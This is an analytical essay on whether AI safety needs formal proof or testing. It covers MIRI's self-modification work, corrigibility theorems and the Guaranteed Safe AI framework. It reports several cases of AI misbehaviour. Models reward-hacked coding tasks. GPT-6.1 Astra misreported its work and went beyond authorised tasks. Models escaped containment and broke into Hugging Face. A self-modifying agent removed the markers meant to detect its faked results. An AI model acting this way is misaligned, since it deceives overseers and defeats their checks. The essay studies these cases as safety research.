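Shah thought people could be confident without either proof or trial and error. For example, he had no proof that his way of catching a flight would work, and he hadn't learned it by missing flights. Another participant objected that nobody can say exactly why such everyday confidence is justified, so nobody knows whether it extends to machines much more intelligent than people. This worry seems right to me, though it also applies to the choice of a proof's assumptions.

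### The argument that proof is the only path

Four years later, the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro defended a position close to the empirical claim. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) argues that proof is the only path to guaranteed control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. Tegmark and Omohundro would allow powerful AI to run only as proof-carrying code, software that comes with a machine-checkable proof that it meets a specification. Hardware would block all other code. AI could write the code and the proof but not the proof checker. Neural networks would help discover algorithms, but Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the deployed programs would generally not be neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify.

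Their argument for necessity has four steps:

1. By Gödel's completeness theorem, a statement that is true in every mathematical structure satisfying some axioms has a proof from those axioms.
2. A computer has finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it.
3. A sufficiently powerful AGI may well find that way.
4. If the AGI is malicious, or a malicious person controls it, it will exploit the flaw.

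The second step works for a completely described finite machine, because either some sequence of states breaks the rule or a list of all the sequences proves that none does. But that list could be far too long to write down. A correct sorting program is correct before anyone proves it, so the lack of a known proof does not mean that there is a flaw. Harm to people also happens outside the computer, so "this machine will not harm anyone" may lack a proof only because the axioms describe people and laboratories incompletely.

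Tegmark and Omohundro's better argument is about evidence. Even if a system is safe, people have to decide whether to trust it, and an intelligent adversary can manipulate what they see. A model that recognises tests can pass them without being safe. A proof is much harder to fake, and checking one is easy. One checker they cite has only 300 lines of Python. They conclude that passing evaluations is necessary but not sufficient for safety, which is true. But they go too far in adding that absence of evidence of risk is not evidence of its absence. By the rule of three, 10,000 tests without a failure do put an upper bound on the likely failure rate, provided that the tests resemble real use and the system isn't gaming them.

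In 2019, Shah called the possibility of an adversary the strongest argument for proof, and thought the argument somewhat true in computer security. He replied that developers can use other methods to become confident that their AI will not become an adversary, but this does not address other people's AI. Tegmark and Omohundro point out that anyone can download and alter an open model, and describe how an anonymous hacker turned one into "Chaos-GPT" and gave it the goal of destroying humanity. A developer's tests of its own model do not protect against such misuse, but a laboratory's formally proven access controls might.

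They also make a version of the normative claim, asking whether human survival is worth $1 trillion or $50 trillion. World output was about $105 trillion in 2023. They suggest drug approval as a model for regulation, because a drug company must prove to officials that its product meets safety standards. But drug companies prove this with clinical trials, so the analogy supports strict licensing of AI at least as well as it supports mathematical proof.

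### Anthropic's bumpers

The AI company Anthropic has taken an approach much closer to Shah's view. Its 2025 essay *Putting up Bumpers* proposes that developers of early AGI systems, which would have roughly the abilities of a human expert, focus on catching and correcting misaligned models, even if they can't reliably predict which training methods will work.

Developers would audit a model at several points during training, using many methods, including interpretability and red-teaming. If they saw a warning sign, they would look for the cause, rewind the training as far as necessary and try again. They would keep monitoring the model after release. The hope is that the process takes fairly few attempts, and that a model that passes every audit is very likely to be aligned. In one early case, tests on partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 found reward hacking on coding tasks, and changes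 to the training partly fixed it.

No single check is reliable enough, so the plan needs about half a dozen that fail for different reasons. That independence is hard to achieve, as it is with separately written versions of a program. If one misaligned model in a hundred could recognise every kind of test, the combined checks would miss at least 1% of misaligned models, however many checks were used.

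Anthropic is frank about a further danger, which is that repeating the process selects for models that evade the checks. A simple calculation shows how much this depends on the difficulty of alignment. Let *a* be the chance that one attempt at training produces an aligned model, and *e* the chance that a misaligned model passes every check. Suppose aligned models always pass, and developers keep trying until some model does. The chance that this final model is misaligned is

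> (1 − *a*)*e* / (*a* + (1 − *a*)*e*)

If the checks pass 1% of misaligned models (*e*) and half of all attempts produce aligned ones (*a*), a model that passes has about a 1% chance of being misaligned. If only one attempt in a hundred produces an aligned model, that chance rises to about 50% with the same checks. Developers would then typically need about 50 attempts to get a pass, so a long run of failures should make them distrust the model that eventually passes. In practice, developers learn between attempts, which raises *a*, but retraining against the checks could also raise *e*.

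The essay's limits are close to what Demski and Kosoy predicted. Anthropic expects both parts of its hope to start failing once AI reasons substantially better than people, and plans to have early AGI systems helping with safety research by then. It accepts that its approach mostly gives up highly confident, principled arguments for safety, and that its understanding will be more like today's machine learning than aerospace engineering. It also sets the normative claim aside, arguing that developers will reach whatever level of confidence is possible in the near future sooner with bumpers than with a deeper science of alignment.

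Much of the disagreement with Tegmark and Omohundro is therefore about time. They want governments to require proofs and hope that AI will soon make proofs easy to produce. Anthropic assumes that competition rules out a long wait. Without that pressure, the case for relying on bumpers alone would be much weaker.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI also uses layers of checks. For its GPT-6 Astra model, it describes monitoring the model's full record of actions and written reasoning, and requiring a model to pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use it. In September 2026, tests of this general kind led OpenAI to shelve its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor. In some tests it misreported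 what it had done, and it tended to go beyond the tasks users had authorised without checking with them.

This is good evidence for Shah on two points. The testers could recognise deception even though nobody had an exact definition of it, and the company acted on the warning even though doing so somewhat hurt its own interests. The cause seems to have been a trade-off. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model had become less likely to give up on difficult tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against unauthorised behaviour.

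Other events that summer were less encouraging. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* recounts how two OpenAI models escaped containment, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about the break-in until a week later. OpenAI then paused new training for two weeks, added monitoring and isolated its test environments more thoroughly.

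On September 20 another model, which was supposed to be offline during training, reached a public chatbot through a flaw in the system that looks up internet addresses. This time, Mint reports, monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. Detection was much faster than the week it had taken before, but containment had failed again. The record is mixed on Shah's test of whether developers fix the cause or only the symptom.

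We cannot tell from the GPT-6.1 decision what the tests missed, and none of these failures was irreversible. They refute neither the empirical claim about much more powerful systems nor Shah's denial of it. They do show a difference between properties that are hard to formalise and properties that are easy to state precisely. Testing found the problem with a hard one, "The model reports its work honestly". For an easy one, such as "No message leaves this network", a proof about the surrounding software might have done better than monitoring.

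### When a proof is worth most

A proof is of little use unless someone can state the property that matters. If they can, the case for proof depends largely on what happens when a system violates that property. A company can correct a chatbot that gives bad cooking advice and learn from the complaints, but it cannot recall a virus that has been released. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore want to secure nuclear weapons and biological laboratories before the chips that run AI and the factories that make them.

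A proof is more valuable when a system faces adversaries, because they search for the rare flaws that random tests miss. A proof rules out those flaws however skilled the attacker is, as long as the attack stays within the proof's assumptions.

Proof also helps when small errors compound. If an agent takes 10,000 steps and has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious mistake at each, the chance of at least one mistake is 63%. Halving the error rate reduces this only to 39%. A proof that no step can cause the mistake covers a run of any length. A proof could also cover a series of AI systems that each design the next, if anyone could state precisely what every system has to preserve.

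A machine that makes DNA to order is a good candidate on most of these grounds. "The machine makes nothing without a valid signature from an authorised screener" is a precise rule, attackers have reasons to get round it, and one failure could be irreversible. A separate claim, that the screener can recognise every dangerous sequence, is much harder to turn into a theorem.

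## Proofs about idealised agents and self-modification

Researchers at MIRI, a nonprofit in Berkeley, spent much of the 2010s on proofs about idealised agents that nobody could build, often with unlimited computing power. A theorem about such an agent does not guarantee anything about an actual product. It is mainly useful for testing whether a concept such as "goal", "trust" or "correction" has a definition clear enough to reason with. It is better to discover that a plausible definition of a trustworthy AI leads to a contradiction before anyone writes the program.

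### Why MIRI wanted proofs

In 2002, Bird and Layzell used a genetic algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. A genetic algorithm repeatedly varies and recombines the best designs it has found. One design used the circuit board's tracks as a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, point out that the algorithm would not have found this trick on a simulated board that included only the features that seemed relevant. Tests in such a simulation would have given no warning of it.

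Soares and Fallenstein concluded that for AI more capable than people, even extensive testing is not enough if it is supported only by a gut feeling that the system will keep working. Developers should also understand exactly what problem the system is meant to solve and why this system should solve it. Researchers can't explain why a system works before it exists, but they can study the problem in advance.

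Chess shows how studying idealised agents might help. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, whereas a player can choose among several moves. Claude Shannon answered in 1950 with a method for perfect play, which is to list every possible continuation of the game and work backwards from the final positions. There are far too many continuations for any computer to list, so Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in the 1990s, relied on shortcuts. But programmers needed the idea of a tree of moves before they could say what the shortcuts were approximating. *MIRI's Approach*, an essay from 2015, recommends looking for problems that nobody could solve even with unlimited computing power, because those are probably the ones where a basic idea is missing.

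The essay's main example is a programmer who has a computer the size of Jupiter and wants it to make as much diamond as possible. The programmer would know how to write a program that maximises a score. It would try every short program as an explanation of the incoming data, keep those that fit, and choose the actions they predict will score highest. But this method uses each explanation only to predict scores, so tampering with the scoring device works as well as making diamond, or better. To pursue diamond itself, the program would have to identify carbon atoms in its own model of the world, and keep identifying them after discoveries in physics changed that model. Nobody knew how to write such a program, however large the computer.

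MIRI was therefore interested in proof mostly for conceptual understanding. MIRI (2016) described its aim as a deeper and more formal understanding of smarter-than-human AI. Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, made the remark in the 2019 exchange about proof as a means to insight. Soares and Fallenstein left verifying ordinary programs off their list of problems because many others were already working on it.

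They also admitted that practice has often come before theory. It did with language models, which can converse and write software even though their developers never solved the diamond problem. This is consistent with MIRI's worry that powerful AI would arrive before anyone understood it, but it also means that programmers managed without the basic ideas for AI much longer than the comparison with chess suggests.

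### How errors compound

MIRI gave special attention to self-modification, in which an AI rewrites its own code or designs a more capable successor. Soares and Fallenstein thought people might well reach superintelligent AI this way instead of building it directly. The result would then depend on how well the first system reasoned about the changes it was making.

Suppose each change has a 0.1% chance of destroying some property that matters, such as a willingness to accept correction. Suppose also that the changes fail independently, and that a system which has lost the property never restores it. After 1,000 changes, the chance that the property survives is

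> 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

A 99% chance of surviving 1,000 changes requires a risk of no more than about 1 in 100,000 per change. By the rule of three, supporting that figure by testing takes about 300,000 independent tests with no failures for each change. Each new system needs its own tests because it may behave differently from the last.

An inductive proof, like the one for insertion sort, would avoid this accumulation. The difficult part is proving that every system with the property builds only successors that also have it.

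### Why a parent cannot simply trust its successor

A parent AI can't check everything its successor will do. If it could predict all the successor's actions, it would already be as capable as the successor. MIRI's researchers call this the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. Similarly, Deep Blue's programmers couldn't have predicted its moves against Garry Kasparov. But as *Vingean reflection* explains, they knew how it searched through possible moves, which justified an abstract belief that it was trying to win and was reasoning effectively.

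The standard model of a rational agent, which calculates the expected result of each option and picks the best, doesn't capture this kind of abstract trust, so MIRI's researchers studied agents that rely on formal proofs. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which introduces a paper by Fallenstein and Soares, accepts that real AI is unlikely to base its behaviour entirely on proofs, but describes proofs as the best formal model of abstract reasoning available at the time.

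In a simple version of the problem, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff analysed in 2013, the parent takes an action only after proving in a formal system *T* that the action is safe. *T* might consist of the usual axioms of arithmetic and a description of the world. The successor follows the same rule and uses the same *T*. The parent would like to reason as follows:

1. The successor will take an action only if *T* proves that the action is safe.
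2. Whatever *T* proves is true.
3. Therefore every action the successor takes will be safe.

The parent can establish line 1 by reading the successor's code. Line 2 looks harmless, since the parent already relies on *T* for everything it does. But the parent must prove line 2 within *T*, and a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 rules this out for any consistent *T* that includes basic arithmetic. Writing □*P* for "*T* proves *P*", Löb's theorem is:

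> If *T* proves (□*P* → *P*), then *T* proves *P*.

In words, *T* can prove "if I have a proof of *P*, then *P* is true" only when it can prove *P* anyway.

Löb's proof uses a sentence *L* that refers to itself: "If *T* proves *L*, then *P*." Such sentences exist because arithmetic can encode statements about its own proofs, as Kurt Gödel showed. Assume that *T* proves □*P* → *P*. The argument then runs:

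1. Suppose *T* proves *L*. Then *T* can also confirm that it proves *L*, because checking a finished proof is a routine calculation.
2. Combining that fact with *L* itself gives *P*, so *T* proves *P*. This reasoning is simple enough to carry out inside *T*, so *T* proves □*L* → □*P*.
3. By assumption, *T* proves □*P* → *P*. Together with step 2, this means that *T* proves □*L* → *P*.
4. But □*L* → *P* is just what *L* states, so *T* has now proved *L*.
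5. *T* can therefore confirm □*L*, and step 3 then gives *P*.

Now let *P* be "releasing this virus is safe". If *T* proved line 2 of the parent's reasoning, it would prove in particular that if *P* is provable in *T*, then *P* holds. By Löb's theorem, *T* would then prove *P*. The same argument applies to every other action, so a parent that could justify trusting *T* in general could also justify doing anything.

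A parent with a consistent *T* therefore can't approve the successor by this route, even though the successor is just as careful as the parent. It also can't approve leaving itself switched on until tomorrow if its only justification is that its future self will act on proofs in *T*.

The same problem arises outside arithmetic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once they allow self-referential sentences like *L*. One such logic includes the assumption that whatever an agent knows is true, which has the same form as line 2. Even the weaker assumption that an agent never believes a contradiction is enough to make another inconsistent. The paper concludes that most models of agency in game theory, computer science and philosophy are unsuitable for agents that reason about themselves. Most uses of those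 models never need a sentence like *L* and so are little affected, but the problem matters a great deal for self-modification. The paper proposes two replacement logics that avoid the contradiction.

### Ways round the obstacle

The simplest way round is to give each successor a weaker system. If *T*₀ is the base system, *T*₁ is *T*₀ plus an axiom that everything *T*₀ proves is true, *T*₂ adds the same axiom about *T*₁, and so on. A parent using *T*₁₀₀₀ can approve a successor using *T*₉₉₉, which can approve one using *T*₉₉₈. The drawback is that no agent can approve an exact copy of itself, and the 1,000th successor, using *T*₀, can't approve any successor. It also seems backwards that an AI must weaken its logic to improve itself, though even *T*₀ may be strong enough for most engineering.

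In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), the mathematician Nik Weaver proposed replacing truth with a weaker notion, "assertibility". This helps when one agent has to accept another's judgement about a particular action. Self-modification is harder, because the parent must approve in advance every judgement the successor might make. Weaver suggested letting the successor think but not act, so that the parent can consider its conclusions one at a time. In a program that rewrites itself, this could mean that some parts of the code are off limits. That restriction seems reasonable for the sake of safety, but it falls short of full self-improvement because the protected code never improves.

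Another approach replaces proof with probability. Consider the sentence "The agent assigns this sentence a probability below 50%." An agent that knows its own probabilities exactly cannot assign this sentence a consistent probability. If it assigns less than 50%, the sentence is true and should get 100%, and if it assigns 50% or more, the sentence is false and should get 0%. In 2013 Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász proved that an agent can avoid this contradiction by knowing its own probabilities only approximately. It can assign the sentence exactly 50% and be certain that the figure lies between 49.9% and 50.1%, or within any narrower range around 50%, without being certain whether it is below 50%.

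This gives up perfect self-knowledge, which seems a small loss. A bigger drawback is that the proof shows such probabilities exist but gives no program to calculate them. Soares and Fallenstein also report that many of the original obstacles reappear in early probabilistic logics.

Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI published in 2016, does come with a program, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it has more time to compute. Each probability can be thought of as the price of a bet. If a statement has a probability of 70%, a bet that pays a dollar if the statement is true costs 70 cents. The program sets its prices so that no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. A trader could do this if the prices had a pattern of errors that an efficient strategy could exploit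 forever, so the program must eventually correct every such pattern.

A program that meets this condition comes to trust its future self in roughly the way people do. Given that it will later assign a statement a probability of at least 90%, it now assigns that statement a probability of about 90% or more. But the guarantee is asymptotic, with no rate of convergence, so the program could make a catastrophic mistake early on and still satisfy every theorem. It is also far too slow for practical use.

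Abram Demski has continued to work on trust between successive agents but has lost interest in the approach based on Löb's theorem. He thinks that probabilistic results can be strong enough, and that it is better to aim to prove safety properties of the whole system than to prove every action safe. His approach is much closer to how engineers treat risk, but it gives up the absolute certainty that made induction over thousands of successors attractive.

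### Leaving the problem to AI

How much this work matters depends on whether an AI could solve the problem without help. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, wrote that even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people checked a design for safe AI, the chance of a disastrous outcome would exceed 90%. He preferred AI that only suggests plans, as Google Maps suggests routes. Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, answered in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) that an AI might work if someone proved its self-modification stable, but that without any proofs, "doom is guaranteed".

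In the same paragraph, Yudkowsky wrote that safety depends mostly on proving the right thing, and that the vast majority of goals that seem plausible at first glance would kill everyone even if someone proved them stable. He was claiming only that stability is necessary and that nobody will get it without proof, not that proof makes AI safe. He gave no argument for this claim in the reply, but the best one available is probably that errors compound.

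Christiano answered the general worry in *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, an essay on the website Arbital. If an AI shares its designers' values and estimates things as well as they do, it can treat the value of having a successor as one more quantity to estimate. The AI might make mistakes, but it would have no systematic tendency to trust successors too much or too little. People don't rely on a formal axiom of self-trust either. They trust their own judgement to the extent that it has worked. Christiano therefore expected researchers to solve the problem on the way to human-level AI, or to be able to delegate it safely to such an AI.

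Christiano also thought the risk would compound over tens of changes, not the billions others had mentioned, because a few large improvements soon make the original work obsolete. Ten improvements of 30% each multiply efficiency by almost 14. Developers can also save up small changes and release them together. If each change carries a 0.1% risk of losing the property, the chance of keeping it is 99% after ten changes and 37% after 1,000.

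Failures may be correlated too. In the extreme case, a single flaw would spoil either all the changes or none, and the total risk would stay at 0.1% however many changes there were. Earlier versions can also monitor their successors. Christiano was mainly worried about errors that conceal themselves, and thought it should be fairly easy to avoid a bug that subtly changes a program's goal while leaving its behaviour almost exactly as intended.

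These are good objections to the figure of 1,000 independent steps. Their weak point is the assumption that the AI doing the work already shares its designers' values. Soares and Fallenstein argued that nobody can safely delegate any AI problem to a highly intelligent system that has an incentive to deceive its programmers. Christiano's argument is strong if the first system is trustworthy, but if it isn't, Yudkowsky's kind of proof would not help either, because proving that the system's successors keep its goals would prove that they stay untrustworthy.

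Jürgen Schmidhuber's "Gödel machine", an idealised design from 2003, rewrites itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. *The Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), from the Japanese company Sakana AI, describes a working coding agent that changes its own code and tests each change on programming tasks rather than proving that it helps. The agent keeps an archive of earlier versions to build on. Its changes included a step for checking its own edits and a record of failed attempts. On one standard set of tasks, its score rose from 20% to 50%.

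The Darwin Gödel Machine also illustrates the danger. When the researchers asked it to stop making up results for tools it had not run, one version removed the markers they used to detect this, and got a perfect score without solving the problem. The researchers caught this by reading the record of changes, much as Christiano would have hoped. But the agent rewrote only the program around its language model, not the model's weights, where a similar change would have been much harder to read.

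### Nayebi's theorems on correction

MIRI's researchers also tried to define corrigibility. A corrigible AI lets people correct it or switch it off, even when its current goal gives it reasons to resist. Suppose an agent expects 10 points for finishing its task and none if someone presses its off switch. It then has a reason to disable the switch. If it gets 11 points for being switched off, it has a reason to press the switch itself. If the two rewards are equal, it has no reason to do either, but it also has no reason to keep the switch working. In 2014, Soares and Fallenstein described corrigibility as an open problem that lacked even a satisfactory definition.

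Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, has since proved that a certain kind of agent is corrigible in a mathematical game. In the game, an AI proposes actions to a person who can approve them or switch it off, and each of the two may know things that the other doesn't. The agent has five separate scores, in strict order of priority:

1. It defers to the person.
2. It keeps the off switch accessible.
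3. It tells the truth.
4. It avoids irreversible effects.
5. It does its task.

Weighting the scores can enforce such priorities. Suppose each score ranges from 0 to 1, and any violation of a safety rule lowers that rule's score by at least 0.1. The task score has a weight of 1, and the four safety scores, from lowest priority to highest, have weights of 11, 121, 1,331 and 14,641. Causing an irreversible effect then lowers the total by at least 1.1 points, while the agent can gain at most 1 point on its task. Failing to tell the truth lowers the total by at least 12.1 points, more than the 12 the agent could gain from all lower priorities combined. The same holds for the two higher rules, so no gain on lower priorities can make up for breaking a rule.

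Nayebi proved that with large enough gaps between priorities, the agent's best strategy in the game is corrigible, however irrational the person is. There is no such guarantee with a single unconstrained reward. The result extends to many rounds and to agents that create other agents. It also allows for errors in learning and planning, and the bound on the chance of failure grows linearly with these errors instead of exponentially. However, no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary and possibly hacked agent is corrigible, so the guarantee applies only to agents that developers built in this way.

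Under strict priorities, an agent that is never quite certain the switch will stay accessible might spend all its effort on tiny improvements to that certainty and never start its task. Nayebi avoids this by having the four safety scores cover only the current step. For example, the agent can fully satisfy the first one by waiting for approval, so it has nothing further to gain there. This weakens safety somewhat, because checking one step at a time could miss harm that builds up through many small, reversible steps.

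A current language model has no such set of scores. Its developers usually train it on rewards that combine helpfulness and safety, and they can't determine its objective from its weights. Nayebi suggests using the usual training reward as the fifth score and learning the other four separately. Developers would then need to measure each learned score's error rate in the situations that matter, including ones where someone is trying to fool it. This is the hard part, though the theorem at least specifies which quantities to measure.

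Nayebi's other main result explains why such a short list of values might be preferable to a complete one. It treats alignment as a conversation in which *N* parties, human or AI, exchange messages until they probably agree, to within a small error *ε*, about *M* different objectives. Even if everyone reasons perfectly, in the worst case they must exchange a number of bits proportional to at least

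> *M* × *N*² × log(1/*ε*)

This is often small. For one person and one AI with 1,000 objectives and an error of 0.001, it comes to about 40,000 bits, or five kilobytes, ignoring a constant factor. It becomes unmanageable only if the number of objectives is enormous, for instance if every possible state of the world needs its own. This is what Nayebi means by calling the alignment of AI to "all human values" intractable.

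The bound is worse for parties with limited computing power who learn by sampling. If rare events matter, the work can grow exponentially with *D*, the number of states of the world they need to tell apart. Eight yes-or-no facts give 256 states, and *e*²⁵⁶ is about 10¹¹¹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Nayebi concludes that in large state spaces, every reward function is open to reward hacking in some states, because nobody can check every rare case.

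This is convincing as a worst-case result, but its relevance to practice is less clear, because people and neural networks routinely learn tasks with far more than 256 states by exploiting regularities. One critic pointed out that language models already take in about 10¹⁵ bits of text in training, which might supply most of the information about human values with little extra effort. Nayebi correctly replied that the bound includes bits from any source, but a large total is much less of an obstacle if the bits are already available.

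### Kosoy's learning theory

Vanessa Kosoy's programme aims for a more general theory, in which an agent that starts out ignorant provably learns to act well. Its central quantity is regret, the difference between the reward an agent collects and the reward the best available strategy would have collected. For example, if regret after *n* steps is at most √*n*, the average regret per step is at most 0.01 after 10,000 steps and 0.001 after a million. Such a bound gives a rate of learning, which logical induction's guarantees do not.

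Most regret bounds assume that an agent can recover from any mistake, which is a bad assumption for AI safety. If an agent faces two unmarked doors, one of which leads to certain destruction, learning by trial and error cannot guarantee low regret, because the first try may destroy the agent. In 2019 Kosoy proved a bound that allows for such traps by letting the agent sometimes hand a decision to an adviser. The adviser must never enter a trap, and must have some chance of choosing the best action. The agent learns from the adviser which actions are safe, and over time it needs to ask about only a small share of its decisions. The proof covers worlds with a finite number of states and actions, and assumes a finite number of hypotheses, one of which is true.

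The requirement that one hypothesis be true is also unrealistic, since the world is much more complicated than any agent inside it. Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism to relax this requirement by letting each hypothesis leave part of the world unspecified. A hypothesis about a street, for instance, might give exact odds for the traffic lights but allow the pedestrians to do anything. The agent chooses the strategy with the best worst case over whatever its hypothesis leaves open. To learn successfully, it needs a hypothesis that is correct about what it specifies, even if it doesn't describe the whole street.

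In 2025 Appel and Kosoy proved regret bounds for a broad class of such problems, including some in which an adversary controls the unspecified part and reacts to the agent's actions. The bounds are not the tightest possible, but they are tight enough to show which problems an agent can learn at a reasonable rate. This is progress towards relaxing the assumption of no distribution shift, because the theorem still applies if the world changes in any way that the model leaves open.

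However, Appel and Kosoy left out computing time, and their worked example of an agent acting over many steps treats each state of the world as a separate entry in a table. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 pieces of text has about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible inputs that are 100 pieces long, which is too many to list in such a table. Kosoy's proposal for alignment, in which an AI identifies its user as a computation running in the physical world and infers the user's goals, is still mostly an outline. To apply any of this to a trained model, someone would have to show that ordinary training produces an agent close to the one in the theorems. That would require a much better theory of why neural networks generalise as well as they do.

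## Specifying safety and modelling the world

The Guaranteed Safe AI framework, which Dalrymple and colleagues set out in 2024, places a verifier between an AI and the world. The AI proposes an action, which goes ahead only if the verifier can show that its effects would be acceptable, according to a mathematical model of the surroundings. This does not require a theory of how neural networks learn, and the AI can be as opaque as any other trained model. The hard work is describing the world accurately enough and stating precisely which effects are acceptable.

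### What each part takes in and returns

The world model takes the current state and an action, and returns what could happen next. The safety specification takes the AI's way of choosing actions and a world model, and returns a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability that someone gets hurt. The verifier calculates that number, or finds a range that contains it, and ideally supplies a proof that other people can check.

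An appendix to the paper puts this more formally:

- A policy π takes everything the AI has observed and done so far, and returns a probability for each action it might take next.
- A world model *m* takes a state and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and the AI's next observation.
- A specification ψ gives each pair of policy and world model a number ψ(π, *m*) from 0 to 1.
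- A verifier *V* computes or estimates that number and returns a set of possible values, for instance everything from 0 to 0.000001.

A guaranteed safe system is a combination of all four in which *V*(π, *m*) lies within limits that people have declared permissible.

The world model returns a set of distributions because some uncertainty has no known odds. A single distribution describes the next toss of a fair coin, but if somebody may have bent the coin by an unknown amount, the model has to include a range of distributions, and the verifier has to cover all of them. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people this way, much as Kosoy's hypotheses about a street allow pedestrians to do anything.

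In a simple example, a controller keeps a machine from overheating, and the temperature rises or falls by one degree every minute. The engineers don't know the exact chance of a rise, but they are sure it never exceeds one in three, so their world model contains every distribution that fits this limit. The specification is the probability that the temperature ever reaches the danger point.

To bound that probability, give each temperature a score of 2⁻ᵈ, where *d* is the number of degrees below the danger point. A rise of one degree doubles the score, and a fall halves it. If the chance of a rise is *p*, the average score a minute later is the present score multiplied by

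> 2*p* + (1 − *p*)/2

This is at most 1 whenever *p* is at most one third, so the score never increases on average. The score is 1 at the danger point, and if the machine starts 20 degrees below that point, the score starts at 2⁻²⁰, or about one millionth. By a standard theorem, a quantity that is never negative and never increases on average has at most a one-in-a-million chance of climbing from one millionth to 1. The machine therefore has at most a one-in-a-million chance of overheating, however long it runs.

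The score is a certificate, meaning a compact object that implies the property and is much easier to check than to find. An untrusted AI could search for the score, since anyone can check it by redoing the arithmetic.

The framework adds three conditions, stated in words. The specification should reflect the risks that society is willing to accept, ideally after public deliberation. The verifier must give a quantitative guarantee. Under the third condition, which is by far the most demanding, the world model must cover every future effect that matters to the specification, overestimating the risk where it cannot be exact.

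The definition is also looser than its name suggests. It allows a verifier that only estimates the probability and becomes more accurate as it runs. The formal statement doesn't require the returned set to contain the true value, so a program that always returned zero would satisfy it. Calling a particular system "guaranteed" therefore needs a separate argument that its verifier is sound.

### Grades of world model and specification

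Dalrymple and colleagues grade the options for world models, specifications and verifiers by how much safety each would provide if it worked. DNA synthesis machines, which make DNA to order, are a convenient illustration, although the paper does not apply the grades to them.

| Level | World model | For a DNA synthesis machine |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, with assumptions left implicit in the training data | A network trained on past decisions about orders |
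| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can interpret | A network that predicts illness from a sequence without explanation |
| 2 | A learned collection of causal models, tested against models that people have made | Software that proposes mechanisms of disease and gives enough weight to the published ones |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Biologists check every proposed mechanism |
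| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics | A proof connects the disease model to the underlying physics |
| 5 | None, because the specification holds in every possible world | "The machine makes nothing without a valid signature" |

The scale for specifications is separate, so level 3 here has no special connection with level 3 above.

| Level | Specification | For a DNA synthesis machine |
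|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The machine makes whatever a customer orders |
| 1 | Human judges follow their intuitions | Staff look over the orders |
| 2 | Ordinary language that an opaque AI interprets | "Refuse dangerous orders" |
| 3 | Hand-written rules for limited properties | "Make nothing that matches this list" |
| 4 | Formal logic that relies on neural networks for some concepts | "Refuse any order that this network labels a toxin" |
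| 5 | Rules that AI assembles from parts, all of which people audit | A long rulebook that biologists have checked part by part |
| 6 | Hand-written rules for comprehensive properties | A full formal definition of harm to health |
| 7 | Everything people might want, in every context | The same, along with every other human value |

One system can combine several levels. Engineers might prove facts about a sensor that hold in every possible world, while using a much rougher model of the people nearby. They can write the world model for an aeroplane's controller by hand, but Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to write the model for something like an economy, preferably as a program that people can read.

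A higher-ranked option in these rankings is not always applicable or safer. The highest level of world model applies only to properties that don't depend on the world, which excludes "harms nobody". Level 4 specifications rank above level 3, but an attacker may be able to fool the neural network that defines "toxin" at level 4, and a plain list at level 3 doesn't have that weakness. For a machine in an ordinary laboratory, the list could easily be the safer choice.

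### DNA screening from specification to certificate

DNA screening is one of the paper's examples. The specification is to refuse sequences that could help someone make pathogens or toxic chemicals, and to accept those with beneficial uses. The world model describes how molecular structure relates to disease. An AI then verifies, for each sequence, that the risk of a harmful application is below a cautious limit. The paper does not work out a certificate, but a simple version could go as follows.

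1. **Specification.** Regulators decide that the chance of the machine making a harmful sequence should be at most one in a thousand per year. If it fills a million orders a year, a limit of one in a billion per order is enough, because the chance that at least one of *n* orders is harmful is at most *n* times the limit for each.
2. **World model.** Nobody can list the set *D* of all dangerous sequences. Biologists instead define a larger set *R* that is easy to recognise, such as every sequence with a stretch of 50 letters that closely matches a known pathogen or toxin. They assume that an order has at most a one-in-a-billion chance of being in *D* but outside *R*.
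3. **Policy.** The machine refuses everything in *R*.
4. **Verifier.** A proof checker confirms that the screening program recognises every member of *R*, and that the machine cannot start without the program's approval.
5. **Certificate.** The proof and the biologists' assumption together imply the limit of one in a thousand per year.

Step 4 is ordinary formal verification, much like proving a sorting program correct. Step 2 contains all the biology, and no proof supports it. The one-in-a-billion figure also means little against an attacker, who doesn't order sequences at random. To guard against one, *R* would have to contain all of *D*. A list of known pathogens can't ensure this, because AI can now design proteins that do the same job as known ones but have rather different sequences.

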